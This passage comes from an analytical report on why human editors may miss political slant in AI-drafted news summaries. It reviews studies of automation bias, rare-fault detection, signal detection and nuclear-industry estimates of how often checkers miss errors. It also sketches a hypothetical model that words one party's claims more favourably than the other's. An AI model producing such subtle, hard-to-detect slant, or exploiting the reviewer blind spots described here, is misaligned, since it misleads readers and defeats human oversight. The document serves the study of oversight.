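If editors behave more like the doctors, they would be about as likely to approve a slanted draft from a junior reporter as one from an AI. They would still miss just as many slanted AI drafts, but "automation bias" would be a slightly misleading name.

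### Checking an AI's work

In the newer experiments, people check the work of AI systems, or of what they believe to be AI systems. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 online workers to review figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table and a claim about it, and the workers judged whether the claim was correct. The researchers had written the claims and planted errors in some.

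Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the number came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In the housing summary, a wrong figure for the size of the cut would be like the swapped digits. A missing argument is more like the last kind, since the editor needs to know what a fair summary would contain to notice it. Editors know more about politics than these workers knew about emissions accounting, so they may catch more than 31% of missing arguments, but there is little reason to expect them to catch 82%.

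Half the workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected a claim. They rejected fewer claims, both right and wrong. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised their criterion for rejecting a claim without making them worse at telling right from wrong. An editor who can approve a draft with one click, but must rewrite it after rejecting it, has the same incentive to approve. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference.

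Workers with a low opinion of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but the test favoured anyone inclined to reject claims, because four of the seven scored claims were wrong. These workers also rejected more correct claims. Where nine drafts in ten are sound, that habit could easily make an editor less accurate, so the result is not a good reason for newspapers to hire sceptics.

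The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias. But the experiment can't show that the AI's suggestions caused anyone to miss an error, because no group did the task without them. Beck and colleagues acknowledge this. People might have done just as badly on the difficult tables by themselves.

### Do experts do better?

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They searched for studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so the number that found it is weak evidence of how common it is. They conclude that professional experience is the most important protection, and that explanations of the AI's reasoning often fail to help people catch its mistakes. Some participants did worse when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, and an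 editor who starts from an AI draft normally sees the AI's answer first.

A few of the studies found something other than automation bias. In one, on decisions about teachers' contracts, people tended to follow an algorithm's advice when it agreed with their ethnic stereotypes. (A reviewer's political beliefs might have a similar effect.)

Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and others, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale with the help of what they thought was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the researchers first gave ten correct suggestions to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.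 The task was a version of the radiologists' real job and required judgement, so it was closer to assessing political slant than reading a gauge is.

Other evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little and cared little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work, and these included all four that found no bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point had an 8.3% predicted chance of following an AI's wrong advice on an easy identification task, compared with 18.2% for members of the public.

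A doctor reviewing a chatbot's diagnosis is probably the closest parallel to an editor reviewing a model's draft. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

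*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants used the AI recommendations, which were optional. Doctors given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations had errors in three of the six cases. If the second group matched the first group's 90.5% on the three cases without errors, it was right in only about 62% of the other three.

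This is good evidence that a short course does not make experts immune to automation bias. It doesn't cleanly measure the harm done by bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. Some of the doctors may have got the cases with flawed advice wrong because they found them hard and had no correct answer to help them. A third group with no recommendations would have separated the two explanations.

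Fluent prose might make automation bias worse, because a language model writes in a confident tone whether or not it is right, whereas a gauge has no tone. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### Ignoring good advice

People also fail to use machines that outperform them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to a language model hardly helped doctors diagnose written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

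The doctors may have dismissed its suggestions, or they may not have known how to use it well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions signs of larger benefits in later trials when doctors had training or a workflow designed for collaboration.

A trial with real patients also found no sign that doctors were copying a model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly suggested what they would have written anyway.

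Psychologists call the reluctance to use a good algorithm *algorithm aversion*, and it often sets in after people see the algorithm make a mistake. It doesn't cancel out automation bias, because the same person can accept bad advice in one case and reject good advice in another. The catch rate depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad. The pathologists who changed their answers 67 times were not very good at this, since they were wrong to switch more often than they were right.

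An editor with an aversion to AI might rewrite sound drafts, which wastes time but does readers no harm. Distrust of the tool that highlights possible slant can be more harmful. If the tool has flagged ten harmless phrases in a row, the editor may well dismiss the eleventh flag even though it marks a slanted phrase, and the newspaper then prints that phrase. This is neither an omission error nor a commission error, because the tool was right.

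## Why rare faults are missed more often

An editor with plenty of time, no other duties and a healthy distrust of the model would probably still miss some slanted drafts, simply because they are rare. Psychologists have found two effects that are easy to confuse. The *vigilance decrement* is a fall in detection during a monitoring session, so that a person misses more in the second half-hour than in the first. The *low-prevalence effect* is a fall in detection when faults make up a small share of the items, and it can affect someone who has just started.

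### Time on watch

In the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and Norman Mackworth devised a laboratory version of the job. In his clock test, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its rare irregular jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but that urging people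 to be especially attentive had no effect.

The pointer's jump lasted only a moment, so a volunteer who glanced away missed it, whereas a draft stays on the screen. X-ray images of luggage are a better comparison, and for those the decline in detection during a session is much less clear. European rules let airport screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, had screeners work for an hour in a laboratory, and they kept up their performance with or without breaks. In a four-month study at a European airport, screeners' hit rate fell during a session only when they inspected many images per minute.

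Time on watch is therefore probably a minor problem for most editors, because approving six summaries between other jobs doesn't require sustained watching. Approving hundreds a day might, but a newspaper can deal with that by scheduling breaks.

### Rare targets

People miss more faults when faults are rare, and giving reviewers breaks doesn't make slanted drafts any more common. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They could look at each image for as long as they liked. Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that they also raised fewer false alarms when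 tools were rare.

Radiologists, who have more at stake than volunteers in a search experiment, also missed more targets when targets were rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. They added them slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

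Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study. But they did worse with the patients who seemed real, even though one would expect them to try harder with those patients.

Airport screeners show the effect too. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later experiment by Wolfe's group in which screeners searched several sets of images with few banned objects and one set with many. They were better at spotting banned objects in the set with many, and the improvement carried over when the objects became rare again.

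Detection can fall much further when a type of target is extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner. Players found 92% of the objects that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest objects. Even if one draft in twenty is slanted, a specific kind of slant, such as leaving out a small party's amendment, might appear in only one draft in a thousand.

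### How a stricter criterion produces misses

Most researchers think that people who seldom see a target demand more evidence before they report one. In signal detection terms, their criterion *c* rises while their sensitivity *d′*, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, stays about the same. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large rise in the criterion when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals' criteria shifted about as much as novices' did. The true shift may be smaller than the pooled average, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results.

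A change of criterion can do a lot of damage by itself. If Φ is the function that converts standard deviations on a normal curve back into a rate, then

catch rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 and a neutral criterion (*c* = 0) catches 84% of slanted drafts and wrongly flags 16% of sound ones. If the criterion rises by one unit, the reviewer catches only 50% and wrongly flags about 2%. The share of slanted drafts missed about triples, even though the reviewer's ability to tell slanted text from sound text hasn't changed.

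The reviewer may also be making fewer mistakes. Out of 1,000 drafts with 50 slanted, the neutral criterion produces about 8 misses and 151 false alarms, whereas the stricter one produces 25 misses and 22 false alarms. That is 47 wrong calls instead of 159. If *p* is the share of drafts that are slanted, the criterion that gives the fewest wrong calls is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

For a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, this works out as follows.

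| Share of drafts slanted | Criterion with fewest wrong calls | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 12% | 1.0 | 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

A reviewer who tried only to be right as often as possible would miss nine out of ten slanted drafts when 1% of drafts were slanted. Real searchers seem to miss far fewer. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets at that prevalence, although their task was also easier.

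The formula gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which a newspaper presumably wouldn't. If publishing a slanted draft is 19 times as bad as flagging a sound one, the neutral criterion is best even when only 5% of drafts are slanted. But an editor who has to explain every flag to an annoyed colleague, and seldom hears about a miss, may treat false alarms as worse than misses.

The criterion may not fully explain why rare targets are missed, however. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. Every few displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This is one experiment with a very dull task, but if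 the result holds up, it links rarity to inattention, because long stretches without a target are boring.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart using hit and false alarm rates. Klein and Feltmate note that someone who stops attending for a while makes fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which looks like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The mammogram study fits that description rather well. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though the difference could be chance. Putting these figures into the formulas gives a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a higher criterion in the clinic. A publisher would want to know which explanation is right because a daydreaming editor needs a break or more varied work, while one who has become too reluctant to flag needs a reason to flag more.

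### A better system with a weaker reviewer

If rarity lowers the catch rate, then anything that removes slanted drafts before the editor sees them should make the editor miss a larger share of those that remain. This is usually not a reason to avoid automatic pre-checks, in which software screens the drafts first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 drafts are slanted and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. The newspaper then installs a pre-check that removes 40 of the 50 slanted drafts and, for simplicity, no sound ones. The reviewer now sees 960 drafts, of which 10 are slanted, so prevalence has dropped from 5% to about 1%. The reviewer's catch rate falls to 60%, so 4 slanted drafts get through. The newspaper publishes less than half as many slanted drafts as before, even though the reviewer misses a larger share of them.

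In this example the pre-check couldn't have made things worse, because even a reviewer who caught nothing would have let through only the 10 that got through originally. A feebler pre-check could. If the software removes a share *r* of the slanted drafts and the reviewer catches a share *h* of the rest, the share that gets published is

(1 − *r*) × (1 − *h*)

Without the pre-check, the newspaper published 20% of the slanted drafts. If *h*, the share of slanted drafts that editors catch, falls to 60%, the pre-check has to remove more than half of the slanted drafts to reduce the number published. A pre-check that removed 30% would leave 35, and 14 of those would be published. Rarity alone probably wouldn't cause such a large fall in *h*, since prevalence would still be about 3.6%, and Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moves more when prevalence changes more. But an editor who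 assumed that the software had already dealt with slant might well check less closely.

The reviewer's catch rate would also fall because the remaining faults would be harder to spot, even if the reviewer checked just as carefully. Software will tend to remove obvious faults, such as loaded adjectives, but miss subtler ones, such as omitted arguments. A newspaper that compared catch rates before and after this filtering began would be comparing an easy set of drafts with a hard one.

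### Does this apply to slant?

Checking a face against an identity card is closer to editing than searching a picture of a suitcase for a hammer is. All the evidence is in view, and the person has to judge whether two things agree, as an editor does when comparing a draft with the record of a debate to see if the opposition's argument is missing. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, showed 100 pairs of photographs to 78 people, 24 of whom had worked at checking identity cards. Both the professionals and the others wrongly accepted a larger share of the fakes when fakes made up 10% of the pairs than when they made up half. In earlier studies of the same kind of task, neither warnings about errors nor extra time to reconsider had eliminated the problem. So the effect isn't limited to searching for hidden objects, although 24 professionals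 is a small group.

Editors also look for several kinds of fault at once, which probably makes them even more likely to miss slant. When people search for a common target and a rare one, they miss the rare one more often, according to *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*. An editor who fixes clumsy grammar every day and slant once a month is doing this kind of search. Slant is also harder to catch because it is a broad category rather than a specific item. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, people searched for some specific items and for anything in certain categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, they missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. When category targets were rarer, they missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones.

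Rarity can also push people's judgements in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items that varied by degrees, one at a time, without learning whether they were right. When one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. An editor who hardly ever saw a slanted draft might likewise begin to object to mildly favourable adjectives, and so catch more slant but also raise more false alarms.

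Feedback seems to determine which way rarity shifts people's judgments. Telling people after every item whether they were right makes the low-prevalence effect larger, and in some tasks the effect appears only with such feedback. Slant comes in degrees, and editors rarely find out whether they judged it correctly, so laboratory figures could easily exaggerate how much rarity affects them. But a lack of feedback does not reliably prevent the effect. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found that people missed more of the rare targets, and radiologists in a clinic get only partial feedback at best.

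This assumes that slant is rare and that a reviewer would recognise it on sight. Slant may instead be common and mild. Cunningham and colleagues' results for the European Parliament suggest that most summaries treat one side a little more fully than the other. If so, the low-prevalence effect is not the problem. Wolfe found that when targets are very common, people become more willing to report them and miss fewer. That helps only if editors recognise the drafts as slanted, and their sense of a normal summary will come partly from those same drafts.

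Some indirect evidence suggests that repetition could have this effect. People judge statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* cites studies that found this for news headlines and for opinions in an argument. Believing a statement is different from finding a summary balanced, so this is only a possible mechanism. Still, an editor who has approved 200 budget summaries that give the government's reasons but only report how the opposition voted may find nothing odd about the next one, even with an hour to review it.

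## How much a second or third check adds

A newspaper worried about what one editor misses can add a second. If each editor misses one slanted draft in five, the two together will miss one in 25 only if the second does as well on the drafts the first missed as on the others. Nuclear engineers have had to deal with this problem for decades, because power plants also rely on people to check other people's work.

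### The nuclear industry's numbers for checkers

Human reliability analysis estimates how much people add to the risk that a system fails. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task. *P-203*, a training course by Boring and Gertman (2016) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the most widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed it at Sandia National Laboratories and published a draft handbook in 1980 and the final version in 1983.

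An analyst using THERP breaks a job into steps and draws a tree that splits at each step into success and failure. The handbook's tables supply an error probability for each step, which the analyst adjusts for stress, the type of task, the worker's experience and any failures at earlier steps. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that sequence, and adds up the paths that end in failure to get the chance that the whole job fails.

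A check is another step that can fail. If an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position one time in 100, and a checker misses the error one time in ten, the valve stays in the wrong position one time in 1,000.

The one in ten is a real entry in the tables. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give these probabilities that a checker will miss someone else's error:

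| Type of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written material | 0.20 |
| Unusual, one-off check, such as watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |

They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. The 0.10 came from an earlier study of reactor safety, and they found no evidence to justify changing it. They halved it for one-off checks, reasoning that a break in routine makes people more alert, and doubled it for routine checks without written material. The wide uncertainty ranges reflect the lack of data. The range for a routine check without written material, for example, is 0.10 to 0.9.

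The factory studies may be more useful to a newspaper than the table. Inspectors in them caught from 30% to 90% of defects. They did worst when defects were rare (1% of items or fewer), when they only looked at the product without helping to make it, and when they had to watch for several kinds of defect at once. The last two conditions apply to an editor who approves a model's drafts, and the first does too if slant is rare. Swain and Guttmann thought plant checkers were better off because they usually know what kind of signal to look for and do more than look.

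### Checks that exist on paper

The table applies only to checks that people really carry out. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a part and then watch over the assembler's shoulder as he tightened it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler told him, then pulled on the wrench while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, until the inspector said that was enough. An analyst who counted this as a normal check would have underestimated the chance of a wrong setting by a factor of ten.

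Editors can easily do the same. If the editor of the housing summary asks the reporter whether the opposition gave a reason, and approves the draft based on the answer, the newspaper has only one check.

Checklists have a similar problem. Swain and Guttmann estimated that people use a checklist properly, marking off each step before they start the next, only half the time. Some reviewers of the handbook thought even this was too optimistic. At one plant, technicians barely glanced at the written procedures, even though they could lose pay for ignoring them. The problem eased only when the plant cut the excess words from the procedures.

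In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann give supervisors almost no credit for catching operators' errors. If an operator forgets to carry out a single spoken instruction to reset a valve, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 0.90 probability that the supervisor will go on believing the job is done, because operators carry out such instructions so reliably that supervisors seldom check. They advise analysts to leave the supervisor out of the calculation. Similarly, a newspaper should probably not count its editor-in-chief as a further safeguard on its AI summaries unless the editor-in-chief reads them.

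### When two people miss the same thing

A checker who trusts a colleague's work expects to find nothing wrong with it and, according to Swain and Guttmann, will often fail to "see" even an error in plain view. Expectations can also improve checking, since people take extra care over a novice's work. THERP therefore includes five levels of dependence, which is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. Let *k* be the chance that the second reviewer misses a fault when working independently. The table shows the chance that this reviewer misses a fault the first reviewer has already missed, and the chance that both miss it if *k* and the first reviewer's chance of missing it are both 0.2.

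| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer also misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

All five are versions of one formula,

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

where *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It is as if the second reviewer simply repeated the first one's mistake in a share *a* of cases and made a fresh judgement in the rest.

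With zero dependence, the second reviewer catches 80% of the errors the first one misses, and a third would reduce the joint miss rate to 0.008. Swain and Guttmann thought real checkers were much less effective, and for routine work they recommended assuming high dependence between successive checkers and giving no credit for a third. Under those assumptions, the second reviewer catches only 40% of the errors the first one misses, and the joint miss rate stays at 0.12 however many more reviewers check the draft.

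Only one experiment was available, and it used experienced inspectors at an electronics plant. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the next two each found about another 15% of the total. Later inspections found far fewer, and those after the sixth found essentially none. If each inspection had independently caught 45% of the remaining defects, two would have found 70% and three 83%, compared with the actual 60% and 75%. Putting the second inspection's result into the formula gives an *a* of about 0.4, not far from the value for high dependence.

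But the third inspection found as many new defects as the second, which fits poorly with giving a third check no credit. Swain and Guttmann's explanation is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a finding. They argued that the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, whereas a third checker in a real plant may see the job as make-work.

Swain and Guttmann called it a misconception that checkers should be avoided because they make the first person careless. If the checker misses one error in ten, the first person would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel out the benefit. Under high dependence, a much smaller increase is enough. In the example with *k* = 0.2, the second editor passes 60% of what the first one misses, so the benefit disappears if the first editor's miss rate rises from 20% to 33%. An editor who knows that a colleague will read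 the draft next could slip that far without noticing.

### Where the weights came from

Engineers have used the weights 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 unchanged for more than forty years. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC developed later, uses the same formulas. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the weights had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once there were data.

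Yang and Park have made a start by estimating *a* from experiments in which students operated a simplified nuclear simulator. Let *w* be the number of trials in which a student failed at one action, and *m* the number in which the same student also failed at a later one. Rearranging the formula gives

*a* = (*m*/*w* − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

The estimates for the eight pairs of actions they list range from about 20% to 100%. The samples so far are small, with 12 to 16 trials per pair and only one or two in which both actions failed. The lowest estimate comes from five students who failed at the earlier action, one of whom also failed at the later one. A standard 95% confidence interval for one in five runs from under 1% to over 70%. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single student who failed at both actions.

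The estimates are probably also too high. The researchers couldn't observe how often students would fail at the later action on its own, so they borrowed a *k* of 0.001 from SPAR-H. That looks far too low for these students, who failed at the earlier action in 6% to 33% of trials. If the true *k* for the lowest pair was 0.2, its dependence was zero. Every pair on the list also had at least one double failure, and a pair with none would have produced an estimate of zero. Yang and Park present the analysis as preliminary and acknowledge the small number of pairs and the borrowed *k*.

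The findings may also not carry over to human review, because the study examined two actions by one person, and the actions of two people might well be less dependent on each other. The study does show that nobody should treat the old weights as measurements, and its method would also work for pairs of reviewers.

### Pilots and co-pilots

Skitka tested whether a second person helps, using the same flight simulation as in her comparison of students with and without an automated aid. This time all 144 students had the aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions about six others. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the gauges and the map, but also worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

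Skitka varied two other things. Students received one of three kinds of training:

- They could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map.
- They must check every instruction.
- They must check every instruction, and people with such aids tend to make omission errors and commission errors, which the trainer explained along with how to avoid them.

For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with each instruction from the aid.

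On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither a second person, the training nor the prompt made a statistically significant difference. Crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person and the prompt again had no detectable effect, but training did. Students who had learned about the two types of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. Telling students to check was not reliably better than telling them that they could.

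A co-pilot may still help. With 48 crews of each kind, and as much variation between crews as Skitka reports, the experiment would most likely have failed to detect a benefit if the second person had prevented a quarter of the omissions. Crews missed 31% of the unannounced events overall. If one person misses 31%, two people working independently should miss about 10%. That is more than one fewer missed event per crew, a difference that an experiment of this size would probably have detected. So the result fits high dependence between the two people, or a small benefit from the second, much better than it fits simply multiplying their miss rates.

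The co-pilots had sums to do, which must have taken some of their attention. They may also have left the watching to the pilot, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

One possible reason that learning about the errors reduced only one kind is that a wrong instruction reminds people of their training. An instruction to press a button prompts them to look at the gauge first, but nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no instruction. If so, training editors about automation bias might help with a draft that calls the opposition's position "an unfunded promise", but less with one that leaves out the argument. Even the best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

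### Two editors and one draft

Students in the same cockpit are dependent in fairly obvious ways. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) give a more general list of what to look for in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, a newer NRC method. They ask whether two actions involve the same people, location, procedures or systems, and whether the actions happen close together in time. They also describe a "cognitive" dependency, which arises when two actions rely on the same information or the same mental model of the situation.

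Two editors on a politics desk who read the same summary a few minutes apart share most of this. Suppose the style guide tells them to open with the government's decision and keep to 80 words. If both follow it, both will approve a housing summary that has no room for the opposition's argument. Or suppose both think subsidies are obviously wasteful. The government's reason will seem to them enough to explain the dispute, and neither will wonder what the opposition said. A shared political outlook is roughly what Kichline and colleagues mean by a mental model, although they had in mind an operator's understanding of a plant.

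Having reviewers who all see only the draft may be worse than having reviewers who share a political outlook, because no arrangement of reviewers makes up for not seeing the record of the debate. Suppose an editor who hasn't seen that record misses 95% of omissions. Two such editors would together miss 90% even if their errors were independent, and five would miss 77%.

Dependence can also arise between reviewers who have never met. Imagine that half of all slanted drafts contain loaded wording, which any reviewer misses 5% of the time, and half omit an argument, which any reviewer misses 75% of the time. Each reviewer misses 40% of slanted drafts overall, so multiplication predicts that two will both miss 16%. In fact they both miss 28%, since

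(0.05² + 0.75²) / 2 ≈ 0.28

That corresponds to an *a* of about 0.51, almost exactly THERP's high dependence. Some faults are hard for everybody to find, and those are the ones left after the first check. This happened even though neither reviewer trusted or copied the other, or slacked off. The electronics inspectors' falling returns may have the same explanation. If so, telling the second reviewer to ignore the first one's verdict won't help much, and the newspaper needs a second reviewer who finds different things hard, such as the reporter who sat through the debate.

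Reviewers with different blind spots could miss less together than they would if their errors were independent, for instance if they come from opposing political camps and each notices slights that the other overlooks. THERP's formulas can't represent this, because the lowest level of dependence they allow is zero.

### Why the numbers don't transfer

Swain and Guttmann's figures apply only when the checker can observe the fault directly and "no interpretation is required", as when checking whether a valve is open or closed. The housing summary needs interpretation at every stage, starting with whether the opposition's argument was important enough to include in 80 words. The figures therefore can't be used to conclude that an editor with a checklist has a 0.10 chance of missing a slanted draft, or that two editors, assuming high dependence, would both miss 5.5% of such drafts.

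Even for nuclear plants, the handbook presents its probabilities as good enough only to compare one arrangement of equipment and procedures with another, and to make rough comparisons between plants. A newspaper could borrow some of those comparisons as hypotheses. A check that involves doing something, such as listing the speakers' main arguments from the record before reading the draft, is probably better than one that involves only reading, but the tenfold difference in the table can't be used to estimate how much better.

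THERP's calculation for checkers also leaves out false alarms. Rechecking a valve takes a few minutes, so a plant can let any checker raise an objection. If two independent editors each catch 60% of slanted drafts and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and either can stop a draft, the pair catches 84% of slanted drafts but also stops 19% of sound ones. If a newspaper instead requires both to agree before it holds a draft, the false alarm rate drops to 1%, but the catch rate drops to 36%, which is lower than one editor's rate alone.

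When a second editor objects to a summary that the first approved, the second may have caught a slant or may have introduced one. If a newspaper counts every objection as a caught slant, adding reviewers will always seem to work.

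## Whether people can recognise political slant in a text

The third premise of the prediction is that slant is no easier to detect than the faults in the supervision studies. Some support comes from *AI's Political Architecture*, in which Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who studies how Americans perceive slant in AI models, writes that contested political issues have no ground truth, so people can only compare texts and see which leans further. But some slant is easy to spot, and the rest is hard to detect for several reasons.

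### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a model produces four drafts of the housing summary, each with a different fault.

| Fault | Example | What the editor needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False figure | The draft puts the cut at 2% of the housing budget when it is 12% | The source |
| Loaded word | The opposition "whined" about the cut | Attention |
| Omitted argument | The draft gives the government's reason but only the opposition's vote | Knowledge of what is absent |
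| Unequal treatment | The draft words one party's claims as it usually does, but the model words the other party's claims more kindly | Other drafts to compare |

The false figure, which makes the draft misleading rather than slanted, is the most like a gauge, because everyone who looks it up will find the same number. To spot the omitted argument, the editor has to have the record of the debate, read the right speech, and decide that the argument in it was important.

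A true detail can slant a text too. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White et al., 2019) gives an example from a Fox News report on Democratic presidential candidates who wanted the government to publish Robert Mueller's findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election. The report mentioned that several of them had also "sought to gather new supporters and their email addresses". That detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning, but here it makes the candidates look opportunistic. To see the slant, an editor would need to know what the story was about and, preferably, how other outlets covered it.

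### One pair of prompts

Nobody can detect unequal treatment by reading a single text. Suppose someone gives a model two prompts that are identical except for the party:

- "Explain in one sentence why the Blue Party wants to cut housing subsidies."
- "Explain in one sentence why the Red Party wants to cut housing subsidies."

A model asked about two parties with the same policy might write, "The Blue Party wants to cut housing subsidies because it says this would hold down borrowing," and, "The Red Party wants to cut housing subsidies because this would hold down borrowing." The first sentence attributes the claimed benefit to the party, while the second states it as fact. An editor could reasonably approve either one. Even an editor who saw both could not easily tell whether the difference reflected slant, because a model often words its answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice.

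Suppose that the model adds "it says" to 60% of its answers about the Blue Party and 40% of its answers about the Red Party. Over a year of coverage, the Blue Party's reasons will sound more doubtful than the Red Party's. An auditor would need about 95 answers on each party to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. The editor's catch rate for this bias is undefined, because no single draft is faulty. The partisan gap that Cunningham and colleagues found in summaries of the European Parliament is partly of this kind.

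### How far annotators agree

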